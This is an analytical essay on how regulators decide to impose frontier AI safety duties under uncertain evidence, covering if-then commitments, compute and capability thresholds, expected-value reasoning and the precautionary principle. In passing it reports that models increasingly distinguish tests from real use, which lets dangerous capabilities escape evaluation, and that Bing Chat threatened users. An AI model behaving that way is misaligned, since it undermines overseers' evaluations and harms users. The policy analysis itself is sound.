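# Regulatory tolerance for uncertainty and the adoption of trigger-based AI safety rules

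## Rules that act before harm is shown

Regulatory tolerance for uncertainty is a regulator's readiness to impose a duty while the evidence of harm is still incomplete. It matters for any new technology, because the technology usually arrives before good evidence about it does. In the 2020s it became a central question in the regulation of frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Some governments impose duties on developers before anyone has shown that a model caused harm, by setting thresholds that trigger safeguards or by requiring permission before release. Others wait for harm to occur before they act. One proposed explanation for the difference is administrative culture, meaning the lasting habits of a jurisdiction's agencies, courts and experts in how they weigh evidence, use discretion and deal with industry.

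The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The tests suggested this risk but did not prove it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results are not a strong argument that the risk is high either.

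Slower and better tests may not settle the matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people given the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 given the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. Too few people finished to distinguish between these possibilities. The chatbot group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Anthropic complains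 that by the time such studies end, more powerful models are already available.

### One model, four rules

Under a demonstrated-harm rule, the state may act only once harm has occurred or someone has shown it to be likely. The company does not have to provide any evidence before release. A regulator, or a victim in court, has to make the case, usually after the model is in use. If the regulator had no stronger evidence than the trial above, it would probably lose, and the model would be released unchanged. The rule still gives developers that expect lawsuits a reason to be careful. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that courts could treat the amount of computation used to build a model as a sign that its developer should have foreseen the harm. But such a lawsuit needs a victim, and a biological weapon could harm a great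 many people before anyone could sue.

A disclosure-only rule requires the company to publish, or file with an agency, an account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, perhaps with its test results, but leaves it free to release the model. The company must be able to show that the account is true, but it doesn't have to show that the model is safe. The company in the example can therefore report that its tests were inconclusive and go ahead with the release. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the measures that require developers to publish such accounts, though European law also imposes further duties.

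A trigger-based rule sets a threshold in advance, along with the duty that follows when a model crosses it. Before release, the company must show either that its model falls below the threshold or that the required safeguards are in place. It must show this to its own management if the rule is company policy, and to a regulator or an auditor if the rule is law. Nobody has to prove that an attack is likely. The rule's value depends on how it handles doubtful cases, such as the model in the example, which sits right at the threshold. The companies in 2025 added safeguards because they could not rule the danger out. If they had waited for proof that the model was over the threshold, they would have released the same model, with the same test results, without those safeguards.

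Under precautionary licensing, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it, and inconclusive tests count against the company. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines such a regime for frontier AI, requiring approval before both development and deployment. Other industries have required licences for decades. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in nuclear power, national regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, operators must prove that their plants stay within that limit, and nobody may build, run or dismantle a plant without a licence. American operators must show that the risk of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

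### Who must prove it, and how firmly

Between the demonstrated-harm rule and the licence, the burden of proof has moved from the state to the firm. The burden of proof settles who must produce the evidence. The standard of proof settles how strong that evidence must be before the state may act or, under a licence, before the firm may. It is easy to run the two together, and the trial shows why one shouldn't. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues put the probability that chatbots raise a novice's success on a typical task of this kind at 85.5%. A regulator who had to show that some help was more likely than not could have pointed to that figure and won. A regulator who had to show it with 95% confidence would have failed. The burden is on the regulator both times, and only the standard differs. (Some help with laboratory tasks is also a long way from a likely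 catastrophe, so a great deal depends on what exactly has to be proved.)

A rule's name is a poor guide to how cautious the rule is. A licensing rule may restrain a company less than a rule that requires demonstrated harm, if the authority grants licences on thin evidence and the harm rule has a low standard of proof. A numerical limit does not settle the standard of proof either. A limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year sets how much risk is acceptable, but not how sure the regulator must be that the operator's estimate is right, which is the harder question for AI.

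There are decent reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that expertise is concentrated in the companies, that some of their knowledge is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it, and that the systems are novel and change quickly. Governments have set up AI safety institutes to narrow this gap in expertise, which weakens the argument somewhat. The more serious worry is that if nobody can prove a model safe with existing tests, requiring developers to meet a demanding standard of proof would effectively be a ban.

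Here, a regulator with high tolerance for uncertainty is one who would impose a duty based on the existing trial, while one with low tolerance would wait for a better trial. The phrase could also suggest a willingness to let an uncertain technology go ahead, and similar terms are used that way elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), for example, describes as "risk tolerant" an approach that gives more weight to lost benefits than to missed dangers. A regulator who tolerates a lot of uncertainty in the evidence will often tolerate little risk. The best-known statement of that attitude is the precautionary principle, a family of principles holding that lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction against serious harm. Whether it is better to act on weak evidence depends on how bad it would be to regulate needlessly and how bad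 it would be to miss a real danger.

### The if-then commitment

Most trigger-based proposals for frontier AI follow the if-then pattern that Holden Karnofsky set out in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment or development.

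In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to the notes, the person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

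The "then" sets two requirements. The developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The first requirement is useless without the second, because someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

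Trigger-based rules appeal for political reasons as much as technical ones. People who expect a model with a dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same commitment. The first group expects safeguards soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than some testing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a similar point, that the commitment fixes who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. But the agreement may be limited, because two people can agree that a dangerous capability would call for *some* response and still disagree about whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of the example that it is.

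Karnofsky claimed that companies adopting such commitments voluntarily would be trying out a prototype for regulation, learning which tests and safeguards were practical before a legislature wrote any into law. He also claimed that the commitments would help developers plan, because a company that expects the dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work backwards to the staff and security it will need by then.

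The second claim has held up better so far. Anthropic says its own policy led it to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it switched on the corresponding set of safeguards in May 2025. The record on regulation is more mixed. Governments did borrow from the company policies, but by Anthropic's account, much of what they adopted was the duty to write and publish a framework, rather than the triggers on which those policies were based.

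Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary commitments alone would probably not keep risks low, because companies would still race towards large commercial opportunities. He also acknowledged that trigger-based commitments suit only dangers that someone can prevent in advance, and that harm that builds up through many small incidents may be easier to handle by watching for it and reacting.

### What a trigger can measure

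The trigger in the example is a capability. A rule-maker could instead use something easier to measure or something closer to the harm. Koessler and colleagues compare the three main options.

A compute threshold counts the floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Compute is useful for this purpose because it is a number that a developer can estimate before training starts and an outsider can verify afterwards. Training runs of that size cost millions of dollars, so the threshold also exempts small firms and university researchers.

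Compute, however, is only an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but neither link is tight. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which nobody could have predicted from the amount of compute used in training.

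The capability that a given amount of training compute produces also changes over time. The same article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched in 27 months by one that needs an eighth as much, which would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶. Developers also get a growing share of their improvements from work done after the initial training, which many estimates of training compute leave out.

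A capability threshold is one step closer to the harm. It depends on what the model can do, which developers measure through evaluations that vary widely in cost and value. Karnofsky describes the ideal experiment, which nobody could run, as giving determined novices the model and seeing whether they can make and release a weapon. The next best evidence comes from laboratory studies with safe stand-ins, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues, followed by question-and-answer tests that a model can finish quickly. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably harmless in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Even a perfect evaluation would not capture the whole risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

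A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly. It might state that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard this approach as ideal in principle but think AI is nowhere near ready for it. There is little data from past incidents, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, and estimating involves so much judgment that it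 could do so without lying.

They recommend using compute, capability thresholds and risk estimates for different purposes. Compute should be the first filter. It is too crude to decide whether a model may be released, but good enough to decide which models get a closer look, and an eight-week laboratory trial for every model would be impractical. Capability thresholds should then mainly determine when a developer needs more safeguards. Risk estimates should inform where those thresholds are set, but should not dictate it until the estimates improve.

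Someone still has to set the scheme's threshold values. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk, although governments had made that a goal at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### Drawing the line and seeing it crossed

A trigger-based rule spares people from predicting when a capability will arrive, but they must still judge under uncertainty, both when they set the threshold and when they decide whether a model has crossed it. Koessler and colleagues distinguish the errors possible at these two steps. A regulator can set the threshold in the wrong place, or set it in the right place and misjudge which side a model is on. Either error can let a dangerous model through or hold back a harmless one.

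People who set thresholds are usually thinking about models that do not exist yet. Karnofsky uses a 10% chance of success as the point at which safeguards are due, but only as an illustration, and no experiment could show that 10% is correct rather than 5% or 20%. Developers have sometimes declined to set a threshold at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that sets aside a group of possibly serious capabilities for which the right threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". Developers also revise thresholds they have already set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

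It is also hard to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged in September 2026 that the models had passed its lower biological threshold, which covers meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known weapon. It judged that they had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons and the replacement of rare experts. The company held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

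The next version, Mythos 5.2, came two months later, with a further exercise involving teams of users. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was still below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a threshold is more a topic for discussion than a rule if nobody can name the result that would trigger it.

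Developers can leave a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests show a model getting close to a threshold, in case they recognise too late that it has crossed it. This is sensible, but whoever sets the threshold must then decide how large the buffer should be. Under a voluntary policy, the developer decides when the safeguards apply, and it stands to lose a great deal from a pause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Jonas Schuett's argument that this potential loss gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

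A legislature can set a strict threshold that applies well before any harm is proven, but let the regulated company decide whether its model has reached it. Someone who read only the statute would conclude that the legislature had a high tolerance for uncertainty, even though the company would determine how much evidence was needed to trigger the duty.

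## When acting on incomplete evidence is justified

The simplest way to weigh needless regulation against a missed danger is to compare what each costs on average. Let p be the probability that the harm occurs if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the safeguards, and e the share of the loss that the safeguards would prevent. Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, society pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − e) × L, because the safeguards are imperfect. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

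p × e × L > C

and the lowest probability that justifies acting is C ÷ (e × L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards on a new AI model would cost $2 billion and would prevent 80% of the losses from a $50 billion catastrophe. If the model is dangerous, meaning that it would cause the catastrophe without safeguards, they save $40 billion. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. A regulator who puts that chance at 2% should not require them.

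### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

Now suppose the regulator has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 15.5%.

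The regulator should act on the alarm even though it is probably false. At a 15.5% chance that the alarm is correct, the safeguards cost $2 billion and prevent an expected $6.2 billion of losses.

A regulator required to show that harm is more likely than not could not act on this alarm. That standard sets the cut-off at 50% regardless of the stakes, which would be right here only if the safeguards cost $20 billion. It also makes the test worthless, because no result could change what the regulator may do. With the 5% cut-off, the test is worth $488 million on average, before subtracting the cost of running it.

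The conclusion is sensitive to most of the inputs, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Probability of danger after an alarm | Cut-off | Act on the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 5% | Yes |
| Catastrophe costs $10 billion | 15.5% | 25% | No |
| Safeguards prevent only 20% of the loss | 15.5% | 20% | No |
| Safeguards cost $8 billion | 15.5% | 20% | No |
| Probability before the test is 0.5% | 4.3% | 5% | No |
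| Sensitivity is 60% | 10.9% | 5% | Yes |
| Specificity is 70% | 5.8% | 5% | Barely |

Poor specificity undermines an alarm more than poor sensitivity does, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones and even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. Poor sensitivity makes a clean result less reassuring. This is a current problem for AI because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection.

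If the catastrophe would cost more than about $1.1 trillion, the regulator should impose the safeguards even after a clean test result, so the test no longer affects the decision. People who believe that AI could kill most of humanity expect a potential loss far above that threshold, which may be why arguments about a particular evaluation so rarely change their minds.

Two governments can treat evidence the same way and still reach opposite decisions about the same test result if one has more to lose from slowing down an industry. On its own, a difference in their rules is therefore weak evidence that their administrative cultures differ.

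The weakest input is p, the probability of a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimating this probability for human-level AI is not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They are right about the data, but a regulator who declines to estimate p still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if p is below the 5% cut-off. The regulator therefore needs to know only whether p is above or below 5%, which is easier than knowing p itself, though it may still be too hard for the most speculative dangers.

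### Waiting to learn more

The reasoning so far applies to a regulator that must decide now or never. Usually it can also wait, and the value of waiting depends on which mistakes it can undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, also in 1974, worked out how the chance to learn should change an irreversible decision.

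The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government can preserve or permanently convert to farmland, without yet knowing how valuable the forest is. If the government waits to find out, it gets a benefit of 320 by preserving the forest if it proves valuable, or 140 by converting it if it does not. If it commits now to preserving the forest forever, it gets 320 or 60 in the same two cases. Quasi-option value is the average gain from waiting, compared with the better of committing now to convert or to preserve.

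Waiting is also the cautious course with the forest, but when a technology is already spreading, waiting lets the possible damage build up. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two irreversibilities, since nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming.

In the AI example, suppose that after the alarm the regulator could order a one-year study that would settle whether the model is dangerous. Acting now is worth $4.2 billion on average. Waiting would be worth $5.9 billion if the catastrophe could not happen during the year, because the regulator would pay for safeguards only if they were needed. But the regulator should act now if there is more than about a 29% chance that a dangerous model does its damage before the study ends. The case for acting early is stronger if the rule is easy to repeal. If the study can run while the safeguards are in force, and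 repeal would recover three-quarters of their cost, the threshold falls from 29% to about 7%.

A further question is whether the prospect of better science should itself make people more careful today. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two societies that consume a useful but possibly toxic substance, whose damage would grow with the total amount consumed. Both face the same risk, but only one expects to learn more about it. That society has a reason to delay sacrifices, because it can match them to the true danger later ("learn then act"). It also has a reason to cut consumption early, because its plan to adapt later means it will bear more future risk, as seen from today, and cautious people set something aside against future risk ("act then learn").

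Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect outweighs the first only if prudence exceeds twice absolute risk aversion, or −v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′), where v is the value people get from consumption. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier. For one standard family of preferences, the condition holds only when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, which Gollier and colleagues consider restrictive but plausible. This coefficient measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often assume it is above 1, in which case the prospect of learning favours doing less now. Improving science is therefore not a general argument for either delay or haste.

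For AI, whether acting on incomplete evidence is justified depends a good deal on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The case for acting before release is therefore much stronger for open weights, although C should also include the benefits of openness, particularly to researchers with few resources.

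### Weak and strong precaution

International environmental declarations address the same problem qualitatively. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even where nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

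In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version, lack of certainty is not a reason to refrain from precautions, while under the strong version it is a reason to take them. Rio is weak in this sense and fits the decision rule, since it rules out waiting for p to reach 100% and takes costs into account. But it sets no cut-off, so two governments can both follow it and disagree about every actual case. Wingspread drops Rio's requirement that the damage be serious and its mention of cost.

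In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Every option, including strict regulation and doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a principle against creating risks forbids them all. Strict drug approval, for example, keeps some harmful medicines off the market but also keeps some useful ones from patients who will die without them. Sunstein argues that anyone who thinks the principle clearly favours one side is looking at only some of the risks.

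Sunstein gives several psychological reasons why people do this. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and fear whatever comes easily to mind, so air travel worries them more than heat waves. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation without proof of harm, and he compares sensible precaution to insurance, but he objects to counting the risk on only one side.

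### Replies to the paralysis objection

One way to resolve the contradiction is to read the strong principle as a rule about who must produce the evidence. Requiring a manufacturer to show that a product is safe does not forbid the regulator from regulating. Sachs (2011) defends the principle this way in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that it gives firms a clear duty to research the risks of what they sell. But patients still lose out if a useful drug stays off the market while its maker gathers data.

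The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) restricts when the precautionary principle applies. Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin to every decision would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road, so he limits it using three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must be ones that could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threatened outcomes must be realistic, which rules out arbitrary fantasies.

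Frontier AI arguably meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet because many people care a great deal about what AI might add above a safe minimum, such as cures for diseases they have now. Anyone who cares about those gains cannot use Gardiner's argument to dismiss the benefits lost through delay. Some philosophers also doubt that precaution has any single core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) instead offers a handful of practices from navigation and denies that anyone can rank them from weak to strong.

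In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein still calls the general precautionary principle incoherent, but he accepts special precaution against catastrophic risks to which regulators cannot assign probabilities, provided that they also count the costs and dangers of the precautions. This leaves a fairly small disagreement with Gardiner. Both would give extra weight to the worst case under narrow conditions, but they differ on how much weight to give it and who should judge whether the conditions hold.

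Ordinary expected-value reasoning weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak argues that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than this without ignoring the rest, for instance by squaring the probability of the better outcomes. A 97.5% chance that all goes well then counts as about 95%, and the 2.5% chance of disaster counts as about 5%. In the AI example, this would lower the cut-off from 5% to about 2.5%, if we treat every dollar as equally valuable.

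People differ in how cautious they are, and Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes is reasonable. She argues that when policy-makers do not know the attitudes of the people they are putting at risk, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This supports costly action on climate change, where future people will bear the damage. The argument works best when the burden of precaution falls mainly on people alive today, so it applies less clearly to AI, where holding back the technology would also deprive future people of its benefits.

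Regulators can accept all of this and still reject the strong principle. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, holds that uncertainty in itself does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider what they could learn before allowing a risky activity, as well as people's aversion to large harms. Courts have had to turn such ideas into standards of proof.

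### The fight over evidence in AI policy

In 2024, the California bill SB 1047 led to a public dispute over whether there was enough evidence to justify regulating AI. The bill would have required AI developers to adopt and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence.

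The evidence was uneven and still is. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but the case for others rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their evidence dilemma is hard because several inputs to the decision rule are uncertain at once. Nobody knows p well, an early rule may turn out to have a low e, and a law that is hard to repeal raises C. Waiting could also do irreversible harm, since a sudden jump in capabilities could leave no time to respond.

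*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard, and noted that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds then in American and European rules. This is partly right, because a rule that is expensive and hard to reverse needs a higher probability of harm to justify it. But the standard should also fall as the possible loss grows, which a fixed demand for strong evidence doesn't allow. The paper still called for early-warning systems and a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a new model capability, to policy responses in advance.

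Casper and colleagues reply that demands for evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Companies may even avoid writing their concerns down, because lawyers can use an engineer's warning against them in court. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a clean record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986.

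They also argue that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. They say the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. This is a fair complaint, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison also proves less than it seems to, because people remember the cases in which the warnings turned out to be true.

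In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that thin evidence may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence and cost much less. They list fifteen such process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

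The worked example supports process rules. At a 2% probability of danger, the regulator should not impose $2 billion of safeguards, but it should be willing to pay up to $488 million for the test. The test is worth that much only if the regulator may act on the result, so a government that collects reports but insists on proof of harm before acting gains little from them. Process rules also vary in how much they burden developers. Registering a model takes some paperwork, while an independent risk assessment could delay a release.

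By 2025 the two camps had moved closer. After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report counts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. However, the physics of nuclear weapons is much better understood than the behaviour of AI models, so the comparison makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are. The report recommends that governments generate evidence by requiring developers to disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and collecting reports of harm.

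Others object to general rules for AI models altogether. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that frameworks derived from the precautionary principle suit generative AI badly, and that rules for specific applications would work better. Such rules are attractive where the harm comes from a particular application, such as a faulty medical tool. They do little to stop someone from using a general model to build a weapon, because that person will not seek regulatory approval.

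Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously have doubted that legislatures should specify the content of if-then commitments in law. After the veto, the newsletter Transformer argued that such commitments meet the demand for evidence, because safeguards start only once tests show a dangerous capability. It said governments should force companies to adopt commitments and keep them, but thought it premature to dictate their content, because nobody knew well enough which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or which safeguards would work.

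In terms of the decision rule, the worry is that e would be low. If a mandated safeguard prevents 20% of the loss instead of 80%, the cut-off rises from 5% to 20%, and the alarm in the example no longer justifies acting. Letting companies choose their own safeguards avoids locking a bad one into law, but it lets them choose a cheap one that does little.

Transformer also warned that legislation might take another 24 months if lawmakers waited for a model to cross a threshold before they started. Anthropic switched to stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, less than a year after the veto. A legislature that started work that month and needed the full 24 months would not finish until May 2027.

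## Why jurisdictions might differ: administrative culture and its rivals

Few legislators or officials estimate p or e before they regulate. They rely on settled procedures for deciding whose evidence counts and what to do when there isn't enough of it. If those procedures differ between countries and outlast the governments that use them, they could explain why countries choose different rules for AI. The American scholars David Vogel, Robert Kagan and Sheila Jasanoff developed the best-known versions of this idea by comparing how countries handled pollution, chemicals and other hazards, long before anyone proposed rules for frontier AI.

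### Polite inspectors and suspicious voters

Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. According to Kagan's (1988) review of the book, *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, Parliament passed short, broadly worded statutes and left inspectors to settle the details plant by plant, often after private talks with the companies. Prosecutions were almost unknown. Congress wrote detailed national standards with fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 a day, and American agencies had to publish their drafts and defend their evidence in court. None of the scores of executives Vogel interviewed in Britain could name a time when a regulator had required something the firm thought unreasonable. He found no clear evidence that either country's policies worked better.

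Vogel attributes the contrast to status and trust. British industrialists wanted acceptance from an upper class that looked down on money-making, so they tended to defer to civil servants who asked politely. American executives regarded officials as their inferiors, and voters suspected companies of cheating and officials of letting them. Congress therefore wrote coercion into the law, and officials could show their independence from companies by prosecuting them. In 1983 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency lost her job after a congressional investigation revealed, among other things, that the agency had let Dow Chemical suggest changes to a draft report on the company's dioxin pollution. Vogel thought a British official would have faced criticism for not consulting the company.

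If these habits carry over to AI, Britain should favour company commitments and quiet consultation, and the United States should favour detailed duties in statute. But the theory mostly describes how regulators deal with firms and explains little about how much evidence they need before acting. For example, an inspector with wide discretion can demand a precaution on a hunch or do nothing for years.

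Kagan also doubts that culture explains the American style. In 1988 that style was only about twenty years old, and for the eighty years before it, state and local regulators had mostly cooperated with industry. It also varied within a single agency. Federal strip-mine inspectors issued far more citations in the Appalachians, where they dealt with many small, struggling firms, than in the West, where they regularly visited a few big companies. They enforced the same federal law in both places, so a national culture can't account for the difference.

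### Rules written with a lawsuit in mind

In an interview, *Regulation in a Litigious State*, Kagan defines his concept of adversarial legalism as making policy, carrying it out or settling disputes through legal contests that the parties and their lawyers dominate. He contrasts it with bureaucratic legalism, in which judges and official hierarchies control the process.

The mechanism is the expectation of being sued. The United States divides power between the president, Congress, the states and unusually independent courts, so a group that loses in one place can try again in another. Legislators who expect lawsuits write detailed provisions that a hostile judge cannot easily reinterpret, and they give their allies the right to sue. Agencies also expect lawsuits, so they build a record of studies and cost estimates before they act.

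A legislature in this position would probably prefer a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to a duty that starts when a model gives "meaningful help" to novices, since lawyers could argue for years about what counts as meaningful help. An agency would hesitate to impose safeguards in response to an alarm that is probably false, even if the expected losses justified them. However, litigation can also force a reluctant agency to act, and American environmental groups have often used it that way. Kagan's mechanism therefore predicts the form of a rule fairly clearly, but its timing much more weakly.

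Kagan mainly emphasizes political structure, which he thinks encourages a combative legal culture. If habits have an independent influence, they should survive a change in that structure. British environmental policy offers some evidence. Jasanoff (2000) writes in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* that Britain's preference for locally negotiated standards "yielded somewhat" to European demands for uniform ones. EU membership thus partly changed an old habit. Britain has since left the EU, so a return to local discretion there would suggest that the habit had survived.

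### What a public accepts as proof

Jasanoff set out to explain why governments that relied on the same science kept reaching different decisions about the same hazards, and why evidence that persuaded one country often carried less weight in another. She argues that each country has its own civic epistemology, which she defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge.

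Jasanoff (2022) argues in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* that Americans prefer experts with formal credentials and open contests between opposing sides, even though such contests make it hard to settle anything. They also like numbers. In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies worked hard to model cancer risks from chemicals, while European governments mostly made qualitative judgments about the weight of the evidence. Britain traditionally relied on senior public servants whose integrity few people questioned. Germany relied on expert committees whose members represented the main interests in society, so their agreements carried authority.

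The trial of novices in a biology laboratory, which estimated an 85.5% chance that chatbots help with a typical task, shows how this could matter for AI. An American hearing would centre on that estimate, with statisticians on each side defending or attacking it. A German committee might agree on safeguards without settling on any figure. If so, the American government would act later than the German one on the same evidence, even if its officials were no less worried. Of these explanations, this one bears most directly on tolerance for uncertainty because it concerns the standard of proof.

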